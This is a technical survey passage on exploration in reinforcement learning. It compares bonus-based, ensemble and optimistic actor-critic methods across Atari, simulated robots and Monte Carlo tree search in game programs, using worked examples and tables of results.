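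In a maze with a reward only at the goal, this was the only method in the main comparison to find the goal. The others included RND, Osband and colleagues' ensemble, and a DQN with a count-based reward bonus. When that DQN was changed only by adding the $C$ term when choosing actions, it found the goal, so the difference came from using the bonus in action selection as well as in the reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long gaps between rewards, the full method reliably explored 12 rooms within 50 million frames, significantly more than the others.

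The protection depends on how well hashing groups screens for counting. If it puts two different screens in the same bin, an action tried on one screen counts as tried on the other. If it separates screens that differ only in trivial ways, nearly everything looks new and the bonus is again nearly uniform.

### A bonus that a network can learn

Wahab and colleagues get first-visit optimism without counting. Their program creates $k$ fixed random networks $f_i$ and trains a predictor $\hat f_i$ for each of them. The bonus for an action is the largest prediction error:

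$$b(s,a) = \max_i\left|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\right|.$$

The program takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + c\,b(s,a)$, where $c$ is a constant. An action unlike anything in the data usually has a large error, so it gets a bonus before the program has tried it.

The simplest way to train a predictor would be to show it the outputs of its random network and let it copy them. Wahab and colleagues expected those errors to shrink too quickly, before the program had explored the later steps. They instead invent a reward for each random network,

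$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a'),$$

and let the predictor learn the total future reward in the way a DQN does. The invented rewards add up to exactly $f_i(s,a)$, so the program always knows the right answer and can measure the error. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a random network gives the values 5, 3 and 4 along a three-step episode. The invented rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5, the value at the first step.

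The predictor learns from its own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate also affects the error for the current action. The bonus can therefore lead the program towards uncertainty several steps away. Here $a'$ is the greedy action in the next state, so the bonus directly includes uncertainty about the greedy policy's later actions, but not about every alternative.

The method is easy to add to an existing program. The main network still learns only from real rewards, and the bonus affects only which actions the program takes. At each step the program updates one predictor, which roughly doubles the computation.

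Wahab and colleagues prove that if $c$ is large enough, any given action will, with high probability, start with a score above any chosen level. Their formula requires at least eight random networks for 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers only the starting weights. Later training could still shrink the error for an untried action and so lower its bonus, which cannot happen when the bonus comes from an exact count. They also do not prove that the bonuses disappear once the program has explored enough, although the bonuses did disappear in every experiment.

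The first test measured exploration alone, on grids with no rewards, over 10,000 episodes. The largest differences were on a grid of 50 rows, with 1,275 reachable states:

| Method | How it explores | States visited on the 50-row grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wahab and colleagues' bonus | Prediction errors added to the Q-value | All of them |
| Same bonus, predictors copy the random networks | As above, without errors from later steps | Some missed |
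| Ensemble with fixed random functions | One network per episode | Some missed, though it covered grids of 30 and 35 rows |
| One network with a fixed random function | Greedy choice | Few new states after an early start |
| RND and ACB | Separate value estimate for reward bonuses | Few new states after an early start |

ACB is a reward-bonus method that measures novelty by the largest output in an ensemble. Wahab and colleagues' method covered the grid even with a single random network. The gap between the method's two versions supports learning from invented rewards. The poor results for RND and ACB fit the argument about first visits.

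With rewards restored, the method learned fastest and finished best on all four small tests, including River Swim and a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The Atari results, over 25 million steps and three runs per game, were less clear. The method beat the ensemble with random functions in all six games, but it did about as well as RND in Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert, and slightly worse in Pitfall. ACB overtook it in Gravitar, and no method did well in Private Eye. First-visit optimism helped a lot on a grid built to require it, but the results from these six games don't show a consistent advantage over reward bonuses.

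### Why a program may need its own data

Some data close to the current policy help a neural network correct its mistakes, even though such data are a defect according to the on-policy objection. Suppose a network wrongly gives a high value to jumping into a pit. If it controls the game, the program soon jumps, loses a life and lowers the estimate. If it learns from another player's games, those games may never include that jump, and the mistake can persist.

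Ostrovski and colleagues measured this with their pairs of networks. The *active* network chose the actions, while the *passive* one only learned from the resulting data. Both had the same design and trained on the same batches in the same order, but the passive network generally played much worse when it controlled the game during evaluation. In about 12 of the 57 games, it greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on.

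They then tested a passive network that started out as good as the active one. They trained one network, copied it, and stopped training the original while it continued to play. The copy kept learning from the original's play. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though the new data came from a policy identical to the one it started with. Extra training on the shared data made passive networks worse.

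The passive network failed mainly because it generalized badly to actions with little data, and small errors about those actions then led it into unfamiliar situations. The usual explanation for such failures is that a network learns from its own overestimates of later values. But when Ostrovski and colleagues removed the overestimation by giving the passive network the active network's learning targets, most of the gap in performance remained.

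The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent.

Learning improved with a wider range of actions or with experience of the learner's *current* mistakes, so these results don't favour narrow data in general. The copied network failed even though all its data came from a policy it had once shared. The passive network did better, relative to the active one, when the active one took more random actions. Greedy play gives the learner experience with some of its current mistakes because it tests actions whose estimated values are too high. Actions whose estimated values are too low still need exploration, so the argument for data close to the current policy is compatible with the argument for exploration.

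### The cost of sharing data in an ensemble

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found the same difficulty inside ensembles. In their main test, ten networks took turns playing whole episodes of 55 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game. Each network produced a tenth of the data but trained on all of it. They compared this ensemble with a single Double DQN network trained on the same amount of data. Double DQN is a version of DQN that reduces overestimation.

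In most games, an individual member of the ensemble played worse than Double DQN. A majority vote among the ten members recovered much of the loss and often did better than Double DQN. But in most of the games where the vote did better, the individual members did worse than Double DQN by a significant margin, so most of the benefit in those games came from voting. Earlier studies that reported only the combined score did not show that the individual members played worse.

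To find out why the ensemble members did worse than Double DQN, Lin and colleagues trained two networks on shared data. One network played 90 per cent of the episodes and the other played 10 per cent. The second did much worse than the first, and the gap was about as large as the one between the ensemble members and Double DQN. Games with a large gap in one comparison also tended to have a large gap in the other. In this set-up, a network that generated 10 per cent of the data therefore did not have enough of its own data to prevent the drop in performance.

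The ensemble probably still benefited from its wider range of data. Its members had to learn from ten different policies, which should be harder than learning from two, yet they played better than the network with 10 per cent of the episodes. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that broader coverage helps, but they did not measure its effect separately.

One simple remedy, a larger replay buffer, helped in some simulated robot tasks but not consistently in Atari. Another, using fewer networks or making them share more layers, improved the individual players but reduced the benefit of voting. Lin and colleagues proposed training each network to also predict the other networks' values, which gives it a better internal description of the game. With this extra task and voting, the ensemble beat both Double DQN and the ordinary ensemble.

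The result applies less directly to the optimistic rule, because the whole ensemble chooses each action together and no member has a fixed tenth of the episodes. Each member still learns from actions it might not have chosen, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how much this hurts. The result also gives the designer a reason not to make the networks as different as possible, even though larger differences would keep the bonus from becoming flat.

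### Exploration bonuses against epsilon-greedy

By 2019, research on exploration in Atari games had focused on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never finds a reward. Published scores had risen from 6,600 points in 2016 to 400,000, but the programs differed in their learning methods and amount of training as well as in how they explored. Ali Taïga and colleagues added several exploration methods to the same learning program, Rainbow, which combines improvements to DQN. They tested each method on 60 games with five runs each, normally for 200 million frames.

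The bonus methods were RND, two kinds of pseudo-count, and ICM, which rewards the program for failing to predict the results of its actions. All of them added the bonus to the reward. The researchers also tested noisy networks, which explore by adding learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights. These are some of the average scores after 50 million frames, with CTS as the pseudo-count method:

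| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Breakout | 48 | 48 | 49 | 51 | 82 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods reached about 5,000 points by the end of training, far more than epsilon-greedy exploration. On the other six games in the group with the rarest rewards, epsilon-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, except on Gravitar, where it did clearly better. Over all 60 games, each bonus helped in a few and hurt by a similar amount in others. Noisy networks were the only alternative that improved on epsilon-greedy overall.

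The researchers checked whether badly chosen bonus sizes or too little training could explain the bonuses' poor results. They had tuned the size of each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned it for CTS and RND on five easier games. Performance improved on those five but not on easy games in general. They also extended training to a billion frames on a selection of games. Among those with rare rewards, the extra training helped only RND, and only on Montezuma's Revenge.

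One possible reason is that Rainbow already replays surprising experiences more often than others. It can learn a lot from a rare success, so it may gain little from a bonus that sends it back to repeat that success. Several games were also labeled "hard" because an early DQN failed on them, but Rainbow could learn them with epsilon-greedy exploration.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that a reward bonus will help in an ordinary game. It is weaker evidence about choosing actions optimistically, because none of its bonuses directly raised the score of an untried action. Rashid and colleagues' maze result suggests that this difference can matter.

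Later work strengthened the case for ensemble bonuses but did not settle it. Bai and colleagues chose to test 49 games rather than a few difficult ones, and their method beat the same ensemble without a bonus in 36 of them. Its mean score after 20 million frames was 765 per cent, compared with 651 per cent in published results for noisy networks after 200 million frames. However, its median score was 50 per cent, compared with 172 per cent for noisy networks, so it did not match them on a typical game with a tenth of the training. Wahab and colleagues' six-game comparison in 2026 did not include an epsilon-greedy baseline, so we don't know whether their bonus would beat that simplest method across the full set of games.

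## Robot control: exploring optimistically while staying near the learned policy

A program playing an Atari game chooses among at most 18 actions, so it can compare all their scores. A program controlling a robot with eight motors has to choose eight torques at once, each from a continuous range, so it can't score every combination. *Actor-critic* methods instead use two kinds of network. The *critic* estimates Q-values, and the *actor* learns to produce actions with high estimated Q-values. For each motor, the actor usually gives the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the program draws that motor's torque from the curve.

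An actor trained this way also learns to exploit the critic's mistakes. Suppose many torques are all worth 10, but the critic rates one of them at 12. The actor moves towards that torque, and the critic then uses the 12 in its learning target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to train two critics from different starting weights and use the lower estimate. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the most common starting point for the work below, does this.

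If the two critics' estimates for an action are 12 and 9, their average is 10.5 and each is 1.5 away from it. The lower estimate is therefore the average minus this spread. SAC uses the lower estimate, so it subtracts an uncertainty term, whereas the optimistic rule adds one.

The right amount to subtract is hard to know in advance. Cetin and Celiktutan measured the critics' bias in ten runs of two simple variants of SAC and found that it differed between tasks, stages of training and even runs of the same task. Any fixed penalty will therefore sometimes be too large.

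### Two faults in how these programs explore

In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) argue that the low estimate harms exploration. If the estimate peaks at an action that isn't the best, the actor moves there and its bell curve narrows. The program then rarely tries the more distant actions that would show the peak to be false. Ciosek and colleagues call this *pessimistic underexploration*. SAC also rewards its actor for keeping some randomness, which stops the curve from collapsing completely but doesn't make the program explore more around a false peak.

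The other fault is that a bell curve is symmetric, so the program draws half of its actions from below the mean torque. Training changes the actor in small steps, so if the mean has been rising, earlier versions of the policy have already tried those lower torques many times.

Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic's low estimate for six randomly chosen states of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One plot showed a narrow policy at a peak in that estimate. This shows that the narrowing happens, but not how often it happens or how much it matters.

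Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) provide better evidence in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1 per cent of its usual size, so that it would need less computation to run on a robot. Performance fell and the critics' estimates became too low. A full-sized actor trained on data collected by a small actor also did worse, so part of the damage came from the data. Using the average of the two critics' estimates, or even the higher one, instead of the lower one recovered much of the loss. On one task, a hopping robot, the small actor with this change sometimes beat standard SAC with a full-sized actor.

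But low estimates can't be the whole explanation. Mastikhina and colleagues also tried several ways of regularising the critic, which means constraining its weights or outputs to keep training stable. Many of these raised the estimates without improving performance much.

### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the low estimate for learning and uses a high one to collect data. It has two policies. The *target policy* is the actor that the program trains and eventually uses. The *exploration policy* chooses every action during training, and the program recalculates it at each step:

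1. It computes the average of the two critics, $\mu_Q$, and their spread, $\sigma_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}|Q_1 - Q_2|$.
2. It forms an upper bound, $Q_{UB} = \mu_Q + \beta_{UB}\,\sigma_Q$, where $\beta_{UB}$ sets the amount of optimism.
3. It measures the slope of this upper bound at the target policy's mean action.
4. It moves the mean in the direction that raises the upper bound, as far as a distance limit allows, and draws an action from a bell curve around the new mean.

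The distance is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a limit of $\delta$ and a single motor, the solution is

$$\text{exploration mean} = \text{target mean} \pm \sqrt{2\delta}\times\text{target standard deviation},$$

with the sign of the slope. The standard deviation stays the same.

Suppose the target policy has a mean torque of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At a torque of 2, the first critic's estimate is 12 and rises by 4 per unit of torque. The second critic's estimate is 9 and flat, because the actor has settled on its peak. The lower estimate therefore gives the actor no reason to move. The upper bound looks different:

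| At a torque of 2 | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 9 | 0 |
| Average of the critics | 10.5 | 2 |
| Spread | 1.5 | 2 |
| Upper bound with $\beta_{UB} = 1$ | 12 | 4 |

With $\delta = 0.5$, $\sqrt{2\delta}$ is 1, so the exploration mean is one standard deviation higher, at 2.5. OAC draws a torque above 3 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for SAC. If those torques turn out badly, the first critic's estimate falls.

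The length of the shift doesn't depend on the size of the slope. A slope of 0.04 would also move the mean to 2.5. Uncertainty therefore affects which way the program explores but not how far. The shift shrinks only when the target policy narrows, not as the critics come to agree.

### Why the program stays close, and what that costs

OAC deliberately stays near the learned policy, whereas an ensemble may keep a program near its current behaviour by accident, according to the on-policy objection in the Atari case. Ciosek and colleagues keep OAC close because learning from another policy's data can make training unstable, and because a wildly different action may make the robot fall and end the episode. The upper bound's slope at one point is also a poor guide to the bound far away.

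The limit was looser than it sounds. The tuned value of $\sqrt{2\delta}$ was 6.86, which would put the exploration mean in the example at 5.43. The target policy would choose a torque that high about once in 300 billion draws. With several motors, the limit applies to their combined distance, so an even split across Ant's eight motors would shift each by about 2.4 standard deviations.

The limit does the most harm when a much better action lies beyond worse ones. Suppose a torque of 8 is excellent, but torques between 4 and 7 make the robot stumble. With a limit of one standard deviation, 8 is eleven standard deviations from the exploration mean, so the program will practically never draw it. The program could reach 8 gradually if the values rose along the way, because the exploration policy moves with the target policy. In this example, though, data from torques just above 4 would push both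 policies back. Even at the tuned limit, the exploration mean would fall in the range where the robot stumbles, about five standard deviations short of 8.

The limit also tightens when exploration is most needed. If the target policy has narrowed around a false peak to a standard deviation of 0.05, a limit of one standard deviation allows a shift of only 0.05. OAC moves the bell curve without widening it, so it does more to correct the equal sampling on both sides of the mean than to correct the narrowing.

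Staying near the learned policy is easier to justify when a bad action could damage the robot. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adapts OAC to tasks with a cost limit by changing both the direction and the length of the shift from the learned policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shifts towards actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. Using a lower bound on cost is also optimistic, so it can make an untried action look safer than it is.

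### The results of 2019

Ciosek and colleagues compared OAC with SAC and two other programs on five simulated robots. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and had the best final score on Hopper. It matched SAC on Walker, and the HalfCheetah results varied too much to tell which was better. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the most difficult of the five. With four training updates per step, OAC's final score there was 5,033 ± 147, about 10 per cent higher than SAC's 4,586 ± 117 (90 per cent confidence intervals).

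The researchers had not tuned OAC's exploration settings on Humanoid, which makes the result more convincing. But OAC also updated its learning targets at a slightly different rate from SAC, and its actor learned from an even lower value estimate. In a separate test, the researchers kept the shift but followed the slope of the lower estimate instead of the upper bound. Performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all on the other robots, so the uncertainty estimate made a clear difference on only one of the five tasks.

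These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Four years later, Cetin and Celiktutan's program reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times as fast as SAC. During training, it learns how much to subtract from the critics' estimates, starting from a deliberately optimistic setting.

OAC also measures uncertainty crudely, using the gap between just two critics trained towards the same targets. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 18 tasks, the gap between two critics early in a run predicted how much the critics of ten separate runs would differ after training ($R^2 = 0.77$). The gap therefore shows which tasks are uncertain, but this result doesn't establish whether it also shows which *actions* are uncertain within one state, which is what OAC uses it for.

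### DEVOTE: three failures and their remedies

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues present DEVOTE, an algorithm that trains a separate exploration policy without limiting how far it can differ from the learned policy. They first studied why uncertainty estimates from neural networks so often fail to guide exploration, and identified three failures.

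**Estimated uncertainty can be too low away from the data.** DEVOTE builds on Osband and colleagues' method, which uses fixed random functions, usually untrained neural networks, to keep several networks' predictions different. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that these functions were nearly straight lines in a simple test. When training cancels a straight line at two clusters of data, it tends to cancel it between them too, so the networks agree in the gap even though their predictions there are wrong.

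Their remedy is to build the random function from $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and offsets $b_i$:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The designer chooses a length scale $\ell$, which sets how quickly the function varies. The correlation between its values at two points a distance $d$ apart is about $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. This falls from 0.61 at one length scale to 0.01 at three, so making the function zero at one point barely constrains it three length scales away.

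They tested this on eight standard prediction datasets, hiding the middle third of the data along one input. The first column of results gives the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a hidden point it predicts badly than to a familiar one.

| Source of uncertainty | Detects unfamiliar points (0.5 is chance) | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine waves, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
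| Untrained networks | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |

The cosine waves were best at detecting unfamiliar points, which matters most for exploration, but the ordinary ensemble estimated the size of its errors more accurately.

**The random function leaks into the reward.** A critic normally learns from the reward plus its own estimate for the next state. If each estimate includes a random function $g$, the trainable part of the network in effect receives the reward

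$$r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the real reward is 1, and $g$ is 3 now and −2 at the next step. The network then learns from a reward of −4. With another random function, whose values are −1 and 2, it would learn from a reward of 4. Wahab and colleagues deliberately use the added part, with the opposite sign, as an invented reward, but they give it to separate predictors instead of mixing it with the real reward.

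DEVOTE also separates the two, by using three trainable networks:

| Network | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Base critic | The value of the real rewards |
| Corrector | To cancel the random function on actions in the data |
| Novelty critic | How much uncancelled randomness lies ahead |

The immediate bonus is whatever the corrector fails to cancel. It is close to zero for familiar actions and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. The novelty critic adds up the future bonuses, so the program can head for an unfamiliar region many steps away.

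To test the separation, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a half-trained policy and had the critics learn its value. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, separate learning gave more accurate values and better uncertainty estimates at every length scale $\ell$. On a running robot, separate learning improved both measures of uncertainty only when $\ell$ was at least 2.5.

The novelty critic adds up the size of each leftover and ignores its sign. Signed leftovers could partly cancel over a long path, as the errors in a single random draw do. Adding up sizes is open to Osband and Van Roy's objection that separate bonuses grow too fast when many steps are uncertain. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that sizes guided exploration better than signed leftovers, but they compared the two on tasks with no reward, where a program loses nothing by exploring too much.

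**Networks lose the ability to adapt.** As the program explores, the unfamiliar region moves, so the exploration policy's goal keeps changing. Networks trained on changing goals often become less able to learn, and a growing share of their units stop responding to any input. DEVOTE therefore moves the weights of the novelty critic and the exploration policy halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps. It does not reset the base critic, so the program keeps what it has learned about the task.

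In a U-shaped maze with no rewards, programs with stronger resets visited more of the maze. After 500,000 steps, an example program without resets was still confined to the part it had explored first, while one with resets had entered the other arm. Unresponsive units don't fully explain the difference, because moderate resets nearly eliminated them and the program still explored too little.

### One policy to explore and one to exploit

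DEVOTE's exploitation policy maximises the base critic's estimate. Its exploration policy maximises

$$\text{base estimate} + \beta \times (\text{immediate bonus} + \text{future bonuses}),$$

averaged over several random functions, and it collects all the data. The program rescales the base estimate so that $\beta$ can be 1 on every task. The base critic assumes that the exploitation policy will choose the later actions, so exploratory detours don't lower its estimates. The novelty critic assumes that the exploration policy will choose them.

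The two policies should become more alike as the bonuses disappear, but no constraint keeps them close before then. An exploration policy that can learn its own route to a distant action avoids the main drawback of OAC's limit. However, the exploitation policy never chooses the program's actions during training, so it may fail as the passive networks of Ostrovski and colleagues did on many Atari games. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate this risk.

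They tested DEVOTE on five tasks with five runs each. The first three had no reward, and the score was the share of positions or speeds that the program reached. The other two gave small rewards for a basic skill and a large one for reaching a goal. In the ant maze, for example, the program earned reward for moving towards the goal, but a wall blocked the direct route. The baselines were SAC, the reward-bonus method RND, Thompson sampling with an ensemble, and an adaptation of the method in *SOMBRL* (2025), which explores where a learned model of the task is uncertain.

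| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Grid with 50 rows, no reward | DEVOTE equalled the best baseline |
| Spiral maze, no reward | DEVOTE explored most; Thompson sampling did well and RND failed |
| Running robot, no reward | DEVOTE explored most; RND and SOMBRL also beat SAC |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | DEVOTE had the highest return; RND was the only baseline to solve the task |
| Robot arm carrying a cube to a raised target | DEVOTE had the highest return; RND explored less than SAC |

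Diaz-Bone and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. DEVOTE's main advantage was consistency, since each baseline did poorly on at least one task where another did well. Tests that removed parts of the algorithm showed that each part helped on the spiral maze and the running robot. Resets mattered most in the maze, while the cosine waves and separate learning mattered more for the robot.

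The researchers gave DEVOTE an advantage in the comparison by choosing its length scale separately for each task, after trying four values to see which explored best. The choice had a large effect on the maze and the running robot. They didn't compare DEVOTE with OAC, so the results don't show how much it gained from having no distance limit. All five tasks gave the program exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and distance between inputs would be a poorer measure of similarity for images.

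### Does optimism still help when networks are large?

OAC used small networks, and part of its advantage might disappear with better ones. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* with BRO, a version of SAC whose critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual model size. They regularised the critic heavily and periodically reset its weights. After a million steps, BRO scored above 80 per cent of the maximum on 33 of 40 difficult control tasks, while the best earlier program of its kind did so on 18.

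BRO is optimistic in two ways. It averages the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one, and it explores with a separate policy that follows an upper bound. Nauman and colleagues removed each feature in turn on ten of the tasks, with ten runs per task. Exploring with the upper bound improved performance by around 10 per cent. Going back to the lower estimate hurt performance more than removing the upper bound did, and was among the most harmful changes they tried, along with shrinking the critic. With a well-regularised critic, averaging didn't cause the overestimation that taking the lower estimate was meant to prevent.

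Optimistic exploration helped when the critic had 1.05 or 4.92 million parameters, especially early in training, but not when it had 26.3 million. Nauman and colleagues suggest that large networks can make up for the absence of such techniques. There may also have been little room for improvement, because the medium-sized version already scored above 90 per cent on these tasks.

BRO also keeps its exploration policy very close to its other policy. It aims for a KL divergence of 0.05 per motor, raising the amount of optimism when the two policies are closer than that and lowering it when they are further apart. At that target, if both policies had the same standard deviation, their means would differ by only about a third of a standard deviation per motor. The 10 per cent gain therefore comes from a small optimistic shift, and is little evidence of how well a policy that can move as far as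 DEVOTE's would do.

A year later, some of the same researchers did not list optimism among the main ingredients of their method. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained single programs on many tasks at once, using a larger critic, a different way of representing values and a learned description of each task. The larger critic accounted for about 60 per cent of the improvement. The researchers didn't measure what optimistic exploration would have added.

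*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the program set its own level of optimism by adjusting two weights on the critics' disagreement, one for the critics' learning targets and one for the actor. The critics' weight soon became negative, or pessimistic, while the actor's stayed between neutral and optimistic. The program beat a strong ensemble method on most of 14 tasks. These results support OAC's division between cautious learning and bolder action only indirectly, because the program adjusts the weights to make its value estimates consistent with each other, not to find more reward.

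Random draws are an alternative to optimism here too. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the critic's training to approximate Thompson sampling, and reports matching or outperforming the main methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

How much optimism helps may depend more on how often a task gives rewards than on the size of the network. *SOMBRL* compares several programs that learn a model of their task with versions that also get a bonus for the model's uncertainty. On ordinary control tasks from camera images, the optimistic version of one program, Dreamer, did as well as the original or better. The difference was much larger when the task penalized each movement, because the original then explored too little. Another program did worse as its rewards became rarer, and its optimistic version overtook it. The researchers repeated that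 test on a physical robot with rare rewards, where the optimistic version learned the task and the original failed completely.

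## Game search: moves that the search never examines

A program that plays Go or chess can try moves in its own calculations before playing one, whereas a robot has to carry out an action to learn what it does. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero try moves this way using *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program runs a fixed number of simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves through the tree of positions examined so far, and stops when it reaches a new position. The program estimates who is winning there and includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path. Each simulation that passes through a move counts as one *visit* to that move.

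Examining a bad move doesn't lose the game, but it uses computing time. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, and Go has up to 362 possible moves. UCB1 would use almost half of the 800 simulations on first visits at the starting position alone. AlphaGo and AlphaZero avoid this with a *policy network*, which gives each move a probability, called its prior, before the search begins. AlphaGo's network first learned by predicting the moves of human experts, and AlphaZero's learned from games against itself.

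### One selection among three moves

At each position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is its prior, $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the move, and $c$ is a constant. Researchers call this rule PUCT. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, $c$ is 1, and an unvisited move counts as a loss:

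| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result | Added term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.088 | 0.638 |
| B | 0.299 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.136 | 0.636 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | counted as 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The search examines A. It won't choose C until $0.001\sqrt{N(s)}$ exceeds about 0.55, which takes roughly 304,000 visits if the averages for A and B stay the same. UCB1 would have tried C by the third visit.

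The delay depends heavily on the value the designer assumes for an unvisited move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that starts from the average result of the position and subtracts up to 0.2. In this example, that would bring C's first visit forward to about visit 42,000. With no subtraction, the first visit would come at about visit 1,000, still beyond AlphaZero's 800.

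One visit may not be enough either. If C's first result were 0.9, the search would switch to it at once, but if it were 0.3, the search would not try C again until about visit 250,000.

### A preference, not a confidence bound

The bonus added to a move's estimated value resembles a confidence bound because it shrinks as the move gets more visits. But two moves that the search has never examined can have very different bonuses, even if their values are equally uncertain. A move with a prior of 0.1 gets a hundred times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.001. Wu points out that if all moves had the same value, the search would visit them roughly in proportion to their priors. UCB1 would divide the visits evenly among the moves.

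The term also grows as $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log N}$, and shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025), nobody has presented a complete proof for this form, and researchers generally assume its designers found it by experiment.

Because $\sqrt{N}$ keeps growing, the search would eventually visit every move with a positive prior. Some programs lack even this guarantee. The search in *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, keeps only the moves with the highest priors and discards the rest, so it would never examine the discarded moves, however many simulations it ran.

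How much this neglect matters depends on the network. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which Google estimated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A University of Toronto article on the match explains that the search starts with moves a human would be likely to play but can choose others if it finds better ones. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 had the same estimated probability, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match. These estimates don't show how often the search visited either move, so the games illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

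### Plain UCB search can be misled too

UCT, the earlier method, applies UCB1 at every position without a prior, and it can still take an extraordinarily long time to find the best result. Coquelin and Munos (2007) show this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with a tree in which the search can stop or continue at each of $D$ steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of $(D-1)/D$, stopping at the second gives $(D-2)/D$, and so on down to zero at the last. Continuing at every step gives 1. With 20 steps, stopping immediately gives 0.95 and stopping one step later gives 0.90, so stopping immediately looks better in early results.

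UCB1's guarantee requires fixed expected rewards, so it doesn't apply here. The average reward for "continue" depends on what the search does at later steps, where it has mostly stopped too soon. The average plus the bonus is therefore not a true upper bound on what continuing could earn.

Until the search finds the reward of 1, continuing looks worse than stopping by at least $1/D$. After it has continued from a position $n$ times, it will do so again only when

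$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge e^{n/2D^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of visits to that position. The same condition applies one step earlier, with $p$ in place of $n$, so the exponentials pile up. Near the end of the tree the condition is weak, and visits only have to double from one step to the one before. But with 20 steps, the position five steps from the start already needs more than $10^{15}$ visits before the search first finds the best reward, and the starting position needs vastly more.

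Coquelin and Munos propose safer rules, each with a drawback. One uses much larger bonuses near the start of the tree, but it divides its visits almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one branch is plainly better. Another computes confidence bounds only for the final outcomes and gives each earlier position the highest bound among the outcomes it leads to. This passes optimism back to earlier positions correctly, much as optimistic Q-learning does, but the limit on its regret grows with the number of outcomes, $2^D$.

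The tree is designed to mislead UCT, since every step towards the best result first makes things look worse. It shows that UCT has no useful guarantee for a limited search, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary games cause such delays.

### When searching makes play worse

AlphaZero plays moves in proportion to their visits and trains its network to predict those proportions. If the search finds better moves, the network improves, and the next search starts from better priors. But a move that gets no visits has a training target of zero, so its prior tends to fall further. The network's preferences can therefore keep the program close to how it already plays.

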